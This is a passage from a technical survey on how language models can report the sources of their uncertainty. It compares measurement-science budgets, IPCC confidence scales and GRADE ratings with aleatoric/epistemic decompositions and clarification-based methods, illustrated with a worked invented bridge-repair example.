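| What the user finds out | Confidence in the date | Confidence in the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| The bridge did close | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The bridge never closed | 0 | 0 |
| The date is right | 1 | 0.90 |
| The date is wrong | 0 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the date turns out to be wrong. Either the bridge closed in some other month (probability 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04) or it never closed (0.20). The chance that it closed is therefore 0.04/0.24, or one in six, and the confidence in the cost drops to 0.90/6 = 0.15. Someone who had only the two separate confidences would correct the date and still trust the cost.

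A report therefore needs to show which claims depend on which others. For each dependent claim, it also needs to give both the overall confidence and the confidence assuming that the claims it depends on are true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes one way to record these dependencies, which is to prompt GPT-4o to draw a graph connecting each claim to every claim it relies on, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

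The problem remains when an answer is split into smaller claims. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) breaks a claim into parts that should be conditionally independent and together equivalent to the original. Three language models judged how well the resulting graphs met such conditions. All three rated GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs as better at preserving the original claim's meaning than those of the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B, but also as containing more overlapping claims. If a list includes both "cracks made the bridge unsafe" and "the eastern pier had cracks", multiplying their confidences counts the same doubt twice.

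### What other fields already do

Measurement science, climate research and medicine each have an established format for reporting uncertainty in detail.

A laboratory can support the uncertainty it reports for a measurement with an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of uncertainty and its size. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of international scientific and standards bodies, publishes the standard guide to measurement uncertainty. JCGM (2008) asks for any detailed report to list every component of the uncertainty and the method used to obtain its value.

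Several of the sources in the guide have counterparts in language models. An incomplete definition of the quantity is much like input ambiguity. A specification of the length of a one-metre steel bar has to include the temperature if the length is needed to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. Variation between repeated readings resembles the spread among sampled answers, and JCGM warns that several other sources can contribute to that variation. An unrecognised error does not appear in the uncertainty budget, just as a false reason that a model repeats in every sample leaves its semantic entropy at zero.

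The budget then combines the components. If a length is the difference between two readings with standard uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$, its own uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2r u_1 u_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two errors. For uncertainties of 3 and 4 micrometres, the result is 5 micrometres if the errors are independent and only 1 if they always rise and fall together.

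This calculation does not carry over to language models. It requires a model of the measurement that links every input to the result, and estimates of each input's uncertainty and of any correlations between inputs, as JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) sets out. No agreed formula describes how an unclear question, a missing fact and random sampling combine to produce "4.2 million euros". A report can list the unclear question and the missing fact as two sources of doubt about the cost, but splitting the doubt 40% to 60% between them would depend on assumptions that the report would also have to state.

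The rule about methods does apply to language models. JCGM classifies components of uncertainty by whether they were evaluated statistically or by other means. It avoids calling them "random" or "systematic", because a random component of one measurement can become a systematic component of the next. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic causes similar trouble in conversations. Anyone reporting on a language model's answer can at least specify whether a confidence score came from sampling, token probabilities or a percentage the model generated.

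Climate scientists separate the probability of a finding from the quality of the evidence for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and its rules come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and from these they judge their "confidence", on a scale from very low to very high. "Likelihood" is a probability, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. (The words are awkward here: a language model's confidence score is closer to the IPCC's likelihood, while the IPCC's confidence belongs in the evidence field.)

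The separation helps most when a probability is near the middle. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and there is strong evidence for that number, but a model that guesses between two repair costs may also have a confidence of 0.5 with no evidence at all. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and to describe the evidence and agreement instead. They also ask authors to report the certainty of a finding separately when it is conditional on another finding, as the closing date is. Authors who know only the order of magnitude are asked to report that, and to give a full probability distribution only when they can determine one.

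However, people find the two scales hard to keep apart. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that IPCC authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The IPCC has kept the framework, and *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), prepared for an IPCC workshop, still cites the 2010 note. If climate scientists confuse the scales even with written guidance, chatbot users probably will too.

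The IPCC looks for agreement between independent lines of evidence. Agreement between ten samples from one language model is also weaker evidence than that, because all ten may repeat the same mistake.

Medicine has the nearest equivalent of a field recording the source of uncertainty. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately for each outcome of a treatment. The GRADE handbook lists five reasons for lowering a rating: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, and publication bias, where the published studies are an unrepresentative selection.

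*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from research on compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins is rated high. For clots in surface veins the rating is only moderate, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase. For swelling it is low, because the studies used an unvalidated scale and the assessments were not blind to who wore stockings. A researcher deciding which kind of trial to run would need these reasons as well as the ratings, because larger trials would probably resolve the doubt about surface veins but would do little for swelling, which needs a better method of measurement.

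GRADE relies on judgment, not a formula, to weigh the five reasons. Its handbook describes the system's great merit as making judgments explicit rather than reproducible, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* accepts that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. A reader who disagrees can still go back to the studies and dispute a particular reason. A model's stated reason for its own doubt is harder to dispute, because the user can't see whether that reason had anything to do with the answer.

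### The bridge answer as a report

The table below uses the earlier confidences for the four claims and adds the closure as a separate claim. The bridge and the documents in the table are invented.

| Claim | Role | Confidence | Source of the doubt | Evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed | Assumed by the question | 0.99 | Almost none | City closure notice | A second official record |
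| It closed because it was unsafe | Main claim; requires the closure | 0.98 (0.99 if it closed) | Small knowledge gap | Notice and a summary of the inspection | The full inspection report |
| It closed in March 2019 | Detail; requires the closure | 0.95 (0.96 if it closed) | Input ambiguity: a ban on lorries began in January | City closure notice | The user saying which closure they mean |
| The cracks were in the eastern pier | Detail; requires the bridge to have been unsafe | 0.90 (0.92 if it was unsafe) | Knowledge gap | One newspaper article | The full inspection report |
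| The repairs cost 4.2 million euros, before tax | Detail; requires the closure | 0.17 for 4.15–4.25 million; 0.90 for 2–9 million | Knowledge gap | The model's memory only | The city's 2020 accounts |

A user who only wanted to know why the bridge closed can stop after the second row. For a journalist, the full inspection report is a good place to start, because it could settle both the reason for the closure and the location of the cracks. More searching would not help with the date, because the notice is clear and only the user knows which closure they meant. The conditional confidences hardly differ from the plain ones because the closure is almost certain. If the probability of the closure were 0.80, the conditional confidences would be among the most useful numbers in the table.

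### What the extra detail costs

The original answer fits in one sentence, while the table has 25 entries in addition to the five claims. Medical reviewers have faced the same problem. Schünemann and colleagues explain that Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, limits its summary tables to seven outcomes. Cochrane's *Update on GRADEpro table* suggests keeping each explanation to about two printed lines at most. To help choose the outcomes, reviewers using GRADE score their importance from 1 to 9. A chatbot could similarly show only the claims that are both important and doubtful, and provide the rest on request.

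Two decimal places can also suggest more knowledge than the system has. Suppose the 0.17 came from 17 out of 100 answers giving a cost of 4.2 million euros. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.10 to 0.24, and that range describes how often the model repeats the figure, not whether the figure is right. The user would make the same check if the system had reported "probably wrong" instead.

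The most serious drawback is that any entry can be wrong. If each of the 25 entries had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the table would have only a 28% chance of containing no mistakes. Some mistakes would do more harm than a missing entry. A user who reads "input ambiguity" beside a figure that the model made up will reword the question, get another made-up figure and perhaps trust it more. An invented document in the evidence column is even worse, because it makes an unsupported claim look checked.

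A system should therefore be able to leave a field blank. Under GRADE's handbook, guideline panels keep a row for an important outcome even when they have found no information about it, because the empty row shows a gap in the research. If the system reported "source of the doubt: unknown" for the repair cost, the user would still know to check the figure and wouldn't be led to try the wrong remedy.

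## What kinds of source can be told apart?

To report the source of its uncertainty, a system needs a list of possible sources, and researchers disagree about what belongs on that list. The traditional list has two entries, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Newer lists have three to five, and sort uncertainty by the stage of text generation where it arises or by what would remove it.

### The Bayesian decomposition

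The traditional division has an exact form. Unlike the cross-entropy split, it doesn't need the true distribution, but it does need several models. Training data never single out one model, so the Bayesian approach keeps every model that fits the data and weights each by how plausible it is. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

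Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of each model's answers. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one model removes any doubt about which model is right, so the spread that remains counts as aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is how much the answer's entropy would fall, on average, if we learned which model was right.

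*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives the decomposition for a finite set of models. Suppose two equally plausible models choose between two reasons why the Ostrel Bridge closed. The first gives the reasons probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and their entropy, ln 2 or 0.693, is the total uncertainty. Each model alone has an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.368 is epistemic.

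| First model | Second model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same total but very different splits, so the decomposition adds information. In the last row the models agree, so the epistemic term is zero, even if both have learned the same false reason.

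The formula is hard to use because a developer usually has only one language model, and with a single model the mutual information is zero by definition. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the formula then counts all the spread as aleatoric, even when the model is guessing. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the mutual information has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models. One workaround is to fine-tune several slightly different copies of a model and compare their answers, but copies that share their original training probably share many of its gaps.

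### Why researchers dispute the two terms

In *Position*, Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers define the two kinds of uncertainty in contradictory ways. Suppose a model has to estimate the probability that an answer is yes, and its training has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum, because 0 and 1 disagree completely. If it means the number of possibilities still open, Kirchhof and colleagues say it is close to zero, because only two remain. A third definition, based on how close the question is to the training data, gives neither answer.

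The case for counting possibilities is clearer when the two-value model is compared with one that represents complete ignorance by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The second model's total is again 0.693, but its average entropy is 0.5, which leaves 0.193 for the epistemic term, a little over a quarter of the two-value model's. Wimmer and colleagues propose as an axiom that complete ignorance should get the maximum, and mutual information violates it. (Their axioms require zero only when a single possibility remains, so they don't imply "close to zero" for two.) Mutual information still makes sense as a measure of how much the next observation would reveal about the right probability. One observed answer would identify it if only two values remained, but would reveal much less if every value were still plausible.

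Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, because what counts as irreducible depends on which models are allowed. If the data follow a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, some error remains however much data it gets. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others call it epistemic because a model that could fit curves would remove it.

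The two terms can also be nearly indistinguishable in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the Bayesian decomposition to image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using twelve methods that produce a range of plausible predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the terms was 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means both terms rank the images identically. (Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999.) Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

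They also tried two separate scores, one from a method for detecting unfamiliar images and one from an ordinary classifier. The correlation between them was only 0.15, which suggests that the formula was at fault and that the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately, at least for images. However, the detector was trained on the same kind of distorted images used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion was stronger. Results for image classifiers also don't show how strongly the terms would correlate in a language model.

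A language model can also ask a question, which an image classifier can't. Suppose a user asks what the repairs cost without saying which repairs. If the model has to answer immediately, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, because more training would not tell it what this user meant. If it can ask, one reply removes the uncertainty, so it looks epistemic. Engineers had met the same problem. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that even the roll of a die, the usual example of pure chance, is a physical process.

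Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have used those two terms for too many different quantities. They would start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong, then work out how much new information from a specified source would reduce the expected loss. The reduction depends on the source, so calling uncertainty "reducible" is of little use without naming what would reduce it. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance each to 1.1 and 4.2 million euros. If those are the costs of repairing the pier and the whole bridge, asking the user which they meant would reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0, while searching the archives would leave it at 0.69. If they are conflicting figures for the same repairs, searching the archives might resolve the uncertainty, and asking the user probably would not.

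Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the old terms for some purposes, as they would plain numbers. They consider the terms useful during training, especially for choosing which examples people should label next, and as shorthand if researchers define them each time. Bickford Smith and colleagues report tests that support the use in training. Selecting by mutual information gave better training examples than selecting by total entropy, although mutual information was a worse estimate of how far the models' uncertainty would eventually fall.

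### Sorting by stage or by cause

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical list of three sources, each with a remedy. The remedy for input ambiguity is to ask the user, for a knowledge gap to look the fact up, and for decoding randomness to change how the program samples. In the paper's example of decoding randomness, Gemma 3 27B was asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. It consistently gave the right answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy when it sampled.

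Random sampling can produce "Ted Cassidy" only if the model gives that name some probability, perhaps because it has learned the cast imperfectly. Greedy decoding would make the answer consistent by always choosing the most probable name, but it wouldn't change the underlying probabilities. If Cassidy had been the more probable name, the answer would have been wrong every time. So the answer varied because decoding was random, and possibly also because the model had a gap in its knowledge.

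The matched-triplet study, *Why Don't You Know?*, left out decoding and used output variability as its third category instead, on the grounds that many proposed sources are hard to isolate or closely tied to one another. The researchers chose the three categories because each calls for a different response. They note that the old division does not fit these categories well, since having several valid answers is not noise and a user can clear up an ambiguous question.

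Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, follow the stages of generation more closely, listing the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding as separate sources of uncertainty. They call the aleatoric–epistemic division too crude because it does not show which part of the process is responsible. But the stages affect one another. An unclear question spreads probability across more tokens, which lets sampling produce more varied answers, so one cause can appear under three entries. The list is more useful to a researcher deciding which stage to vary in an experiment than to somebody deciding what to do about an answer, because uncertainty in the token probabilities has no remedy of its own.

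Prompt wording can be a source as well. Yang, Hao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models*, divide the entropy of one model's answers among any factors that a researcher chooses to vary. With two factors, such as the documents in the prompt, $d$, and the wording, $r$, the formula is

$$H(y\mid x) = I(y;d\mid x) + I(y;r\mid d,x) + H(y\mid d,r,x)$$

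The shares can depend on which factor comes first. As an extreme example, suppose a model answers "4.2 million" if the prompt is formal and includes a newspaper article, or is informal and has no article, and "1.1 million" otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the total uncertainty is 0.69. Knowing only whether the article is there does not help predict the answer, so with the documents first, their share is 0 and the wording gets all 0.69. With the wording first, the shares swap. Yang, Hao and colleagues choose the order to suit the task and the way the factors depend on each other, so a statement such as "70% of the doubt comes from the wording" needs to include the order.

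They also offer a useful rule for separating wording from ambiguity: a factor belongs to the question itself if changing it changes the right answer. Replacing "cost" with "price" doesn't change the right answer, but replacing "the pier" with "the bridge" does. Taparia and colleagues don't fully separate the two, because they measure input ambiguity with paraphrases that are supposed to keep the meaning. A high score may show only that the model is sensitive to wording, in which case the user has nothing to clarify.

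### Four sources in "Uncertainty Profiles"

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, separate wording from ambiguity. They divide uncertainty by source into surface-form (trouble with the wording), aleatoric (an ambiguous question), epistemic (missing knowledge or poor reasoning) and operational (slips while producing the answer). The model paraphrases a question, clarifies it, answers it and then checks the answer, and they estimate each source from one part of this process.

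They tested how well each estimate picked out difficult questions, meaning those a model answered correctly in less than 70% of 32 attempts. These are the AUROC values, averaged over four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters:

| Estimate | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | 0.514 | 0.611 | 0.504 |
| Aleatoric | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.448 |
| Epistemic | 0.868 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
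| Operational | 0.552 | 0.837 | 0.717 |

The high epistemic values prove little, because that estimate is the entropy of the checked answers. If a model's answers scatter so widely that none reaches 70%, the question is difficult by definition, whatever caused the scatter. The low aleatoric values also prove little because, as Guo and colleagues say, these datasets contain few ambiguous questions. More importantly, no question came with a known source of uncertainty, so the test shows which estimates predict mistakes, but not whether the "epistemic" estimate detects missing knowledge in particular.

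Guo and colleagues then compared eight existing uncertainty scores with their four estimates, using five models and 150 questions from each dataset. One score, designed to measure epistemic uncertainty by repeated prompting, shared much more information with the epistemic estimate on mathematics and trivia questions than on other questions. On mathematics questions, the models' stated confidence shared little information with most of the estimates. These results suggest that what a score measures changes with the task, but this conclusion depends on the four estimates being right.

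On three of the four datasets, the epistemic and operational estimates fell as questions became easier, while the other two estimates stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stable estimates reflect something intrinsic to the question. A simpler explanation for the surface-form estimate is that it measures how much the paraphrases differ from the original wording and doesn't use the model's answers, so there is little reason to expect it to change with difficulty.

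### Four hard cases

The table applies three of the lists to awkward versions of the bridge example. Some placements are a matter of judgement because the papers do not discuss every case.

| Case | Aleatoric or epistemic | Input, knowledge, decoding | *Uncertainty Profiles* | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city revised the cost after the model's training | Epistemic | Knowledge | Epistemic | Looking up the current figure |
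| Two newspapers give different closing dates | Either | Knowledge, loosely | Epistemic, loosely | Checking which newspaper is right |
| The bridge never closed | No good fit | No good fit | No good fit | Correcting the question |
| The model adds two invoices wrongly | Epistemic, loosely | No good fit | Operational or epistemic | Redoing the sum |

The outdated cost is the easiest to classify. Taparia et al. and Lin et al. both group outdated information with missing knowledge, and the remedy is a search. The question could also be ambiguous about time if the user did not say whether they wanted the original cost or the latest one.

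The lists classify conflicting evidence differently. Liu and colleagues treat contradictions in the training data as aleatoric, *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024) lists contradictory knowledge separately from missing evidence, and Lin and colleagues put contradictory search results under tools and the environment. A separate category makes sense because conflicting evidence needs a different remedy from missing evidence. A model that has found two closing dates in two newspaper articles already has plenty of information, and another search may only return the same articles. It has to find out which newspaper is more reliable, or report both dates. Treating the dates as output variability would be a mistake, since at most one of them is right.

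Questions with false premises are the hardest to classify as either ambiguity or a knowledge gap. The question "When did the bridge close?" is clear even if the bridge never closed, so asking what the user meant would not help. The model may even have learned that the bridge stayed open, in which case it has no knowledge gap. If it still answers as if the bridge had closed and gives a different date in each sample, the spread will look like a knowledge gap, and a system that responds by searching for the closing date will be looking for a date that doesn't exist.

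Guo and colleagues count arithmetic mistakes as operational, but they also put poor reasoning under epistemic uncertainty. A slip that the model corrects when it checks its work is therefore operational, while the same slip may become epistemic if the model keeps making it, even though a calculator would fix both. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes another list that has a category for reasoning steps, which fits these mistakes better. The three scores of Taparia and colleagues predicted mistakes on GSM8K poorly, with AUROC values of 0.33 to 0.60. That is weak evidence against their categories because they marked answers by word overlap with a reference, which is a poor way to judge arithmetic.

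### Overlap, coverage and action

The categories overlap. Taparia and colleagues warn that their three scores do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous prompt can also increase the variation from sampling. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a label for questions with both an ambiguity and a knowledge gap. Even for questions labeled only "knowledge gap", clarification reduced the model's uncertainty by about 21% to 52% in the reported results. A system should therefore be able to assign more than one source of uncertainty to a claim.

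No list of sources is complete. Lin and colleagues add three sources for models that work as agents: unreliable tools, mistakes carried over from earlier steps, and false claims accepted from other agents. But their five categories have no obvious place for a false premise, which is another reason to let a system report the source as unknown.

If a report to a user separates sources of uncertainty only when they call for different actions, it should list missing and conflicting evidence separately, but token probabilities and decoding don't need separate entries. The right number of categories then depends on what the system can do. A system that can neither search nor compare documents gains little from distinguishing missing from conflicting evidence, unless it passes the distinction to a person who can do both.

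## How can the source be inferred from a model's answers?

If a user asks "What did the Ostrel Bridge repairs cost?" ten times and gets several different figures, the user can't tell from the figures alone why they differ. A researcher can learn more by changing one thing and asking again. If the answers agree once the question specifies the pier, the original question was probably ambiguous. If they still vary, the model probably lacks the information. Researchers have tried changing the question, the model and the random draws, and have also used a second model to identify the cause from the conflicting answers.

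### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, change the question. A language model writes several clarified versions of it, ideally one for each way of reading it. The model under test answers each version several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into two terms:

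$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_c[p(y\mid x,c)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(y;c\mid x)}_{\text{between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[H(p(y\mid x,c))\big]}_{\text{within clarifications}}$$

Here $c$ is a clarification. The mutual information, $I$, measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another. The other term is the average spread of answers within a clarification.

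This method uses the Bayesian decomposition with clarifications in place of models, which reverses the kind of uncertainty each term measures. In the Bayesian version, disagreement between models is epistemic and the spread within each model is aleatoric. Here, disagreement between clarifications is aleatoric because it comes from the question, and Hou and colleagues treat the spread within each clarification as epistemic.

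Suppose the question about repair costs has two equally likely readings, and the model gives these figures in millions of euros:

| Answers about the pier | Answers about the whole bridge | Total | Between (ambiguity) | Within (knowledge gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.1 | Always 4.2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1.1 and 4.2 equally often | 1.1 and 4.2 equally often | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% 1.1, 10% 4.2 | 10% 1.1, 90% 4.2 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
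| Always 4.2 | Always 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model always gives 1.1 for the pier and 4.2 for the bridge, the only uncertainty is which cost the user wants, and the user can resolve it by saying so. If it gives both figures equally often under either reading, clarifying the question does not help. The 90/10 case has the same probabilities and resulting numbers as the example of two Bayesian models that disagreed about why the bridge closed, but in that example 0.368 was the epistemic part.

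Clarification can also reveal an ambiguity that sampling misses. If a model always answers for the whole bridge, repeated samples of the original question give the same answer, but the clarified versions of the question still get two different answers.

Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA. The ambiguity term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, against 0.549 for semantic entropy. They also tried the Bayesian split, varying the worked examples in the prompt as an easier substitute for varying the model. Its aleatoric term reached only 0.536. When they replaced GPT-4's clarifications with the dataset's own, the AUROC of the ambiguity term rose to 0.898, so a large part of the difficulty is writing good clarifications. On AmbigInst, a set of deliberately unclear instructions they built, the method reached 0.813 with generated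 clarifications and 0.967 with the dataset's.

They did not test the other term separately as a measure of missing knowledge. They say that treating it as epistemic uncertainty assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Name a desert animal" breaks that assumption because the request is clear but has many correct answers. Clarifying it changes little, so a model that can name ten animals will seem to lack knowledge.

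Small samples can also make ignorance look like ambiguity. Suppose a clear question gets two clarifications that mean the same thing, and the model guesses evenly among ten possible answers. The true ambiguity term is zero, but if the model is sampled ten times on each version, the two sets of answers will differ by chance and the estimated term will average about 0.27. Hou and colleagues report an average of 0.28 for the clear AmbigQA questions and 0.67 for the ambiguous ones, so guessing may account for part of both figures.

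*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to a clinical system that turns a question into a database query. One score measures the spread across interpretations of the question, and another measures how unstable the results are once the interpretation is known. The two scores are meant to help staff decide whether to reword the question or review the query. The overall entropy remains the score for predicting failures.

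### What counts as a clarification

A clarifying model can also change the question by mistake. If it turned the repair question into "What did the inspection cost?", the answers would differ between versions and the ambiguity term would rise, even though the original question was no more ambiguous. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) require a valid clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as one.

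They also separate the ambiguity of a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can act on. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer, although the question is just as ambiguous.

CircleClar, a method from Tang and colleagues, estimates which valid answers a model has available. The model lists every plausible answer, writes a clarified question to fit each one, and then answers each clarified question several times. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. Across three datasets and four models, it recovered the set of available answers best in 7 of the 12 combinations. Most of the earlier methods in the comparison performed close to chance at detecting whether a model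 had at least two valid answers.

Two of their findings also matter for the other methods in this section. They found annotation errors in AmbigQA, which add some noise to any AUROC based on the original labels, and built a cleaner set of 100 questions. They also warn that a false answer passes their check if the model repeats it consistently.

Their rule for acting on the result is more debatable. They propose that if the model has only one valid answer, the system should give it. That makes sense if the system can only draw on what the model learned. But if the system can also search, and the user wanted the cost of the pier, asking which repairs they meant would still help, because the system could then look up a figure the model never learned.

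### Measuring degrees of similarity

Grouping answers by meaning forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair. *Spectral Uncertainty*, a method from Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keeps the clarifications but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula turns each pair of embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarities form a matrix. After dividing it by the number of answers, Walha and colleagues take the entropy of its eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$:

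$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Identical answers give an entropy of 0 and completely different ones give 0.69, the same as with groups. Answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, whereas grouping would give either 0 or 0.69. The ambiguity term is again the entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy within each clarification.

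Walha and colleagues had GPT-4o write the clarifications and measured how well each score detected ambiguity. These are the AUROC values:

| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spectral Uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

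Measuring degrees of similarity between answers helps a lot with AmbigInst's obvious ambiguities. On real questions it helps one model a little and the other hardly at all, and with only 200 questions, a difference of several points could be due to chance. Similarity may also be poor at separating answers that differ only in a number. An embedding could treat "The repairs cost 1.1 million euros" and "The repairs cost 4.2 million euros" as almost the same because they share nearly every word.

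The experiments test the ambiguity term against ambiguity labels and the total uncertainty against wrong answers. As in Hou and colleagues' work, no experiment tests the epistemic term separately.

### Varying the wording, the model and the random draws

Taparia and colleagues try to measure input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness separately. For each question, they collect five answers in each of three ways and compute the semantic entropy of each set:

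- For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases, and the model answers each one with greedy decoding.
- For knowledge gaps, five slightly different copies of the model answer the original question with greedy decoding. Each copy has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, trained from a different random seed.
- For decoding randomness, the model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

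They then measured how well each entropy predicted wrong answers, on trivia questions and on school mathematics (GSM8K). These are the AUROC values:

| Dataset | Model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

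The knowledge score is the most surprising. TriviaQA mainly tests whether a model can recall facts, so most mistakes on it are presumably knowledge gaps, yet the score for knowledge gaps was no better than guessing. The likely reason is that the five copies were too alike. Taparia and colleagues trained each adapter for a single pass over the data. If the copies nearly always gave the same answer, nearly every question would have an entropy of zero, and the AUROC would be about 0.5 whatever the copies had failed to learn. (This assumes the usual half credit for ties. The formula in their appendix gives none.)

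Evidence from other models supports this explanation, although nobody has tested it on these copies. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that predict text one character at a time, and compared models trained separately from the start with models that shared part of their training. According to their fitted formula, models that split off after 62.5% of training disagree about 70% less than separate models. When they trained only LoRA adapters from that point, the disagreement was another two to four times smaller, or roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between separate models.

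The decoding score doesn't isolate decoding either. It is the ordinary semantic entropy of repeated samples, which Hou and colleagues call total uncertainty.

The GSM8K results are hard to interpret. An AUROC of 0.334 would mean that Gemma's wrong answers usually varied less than its right ones, but it isn't clear how Taparia and colleagues marked the answers. Their main text describes using word overlap, while their appendix describes checking that each answer implies the other.

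### Do paraphrases measure ambiguity?

The input score predicted Gemma's trivia mistakes best, but that doesn't mean the questions were ambiguous. One of Taparia and colleagues' examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. Its input score is 0.72, even though the question has only one reading and all five paraphrases have the same meaning.

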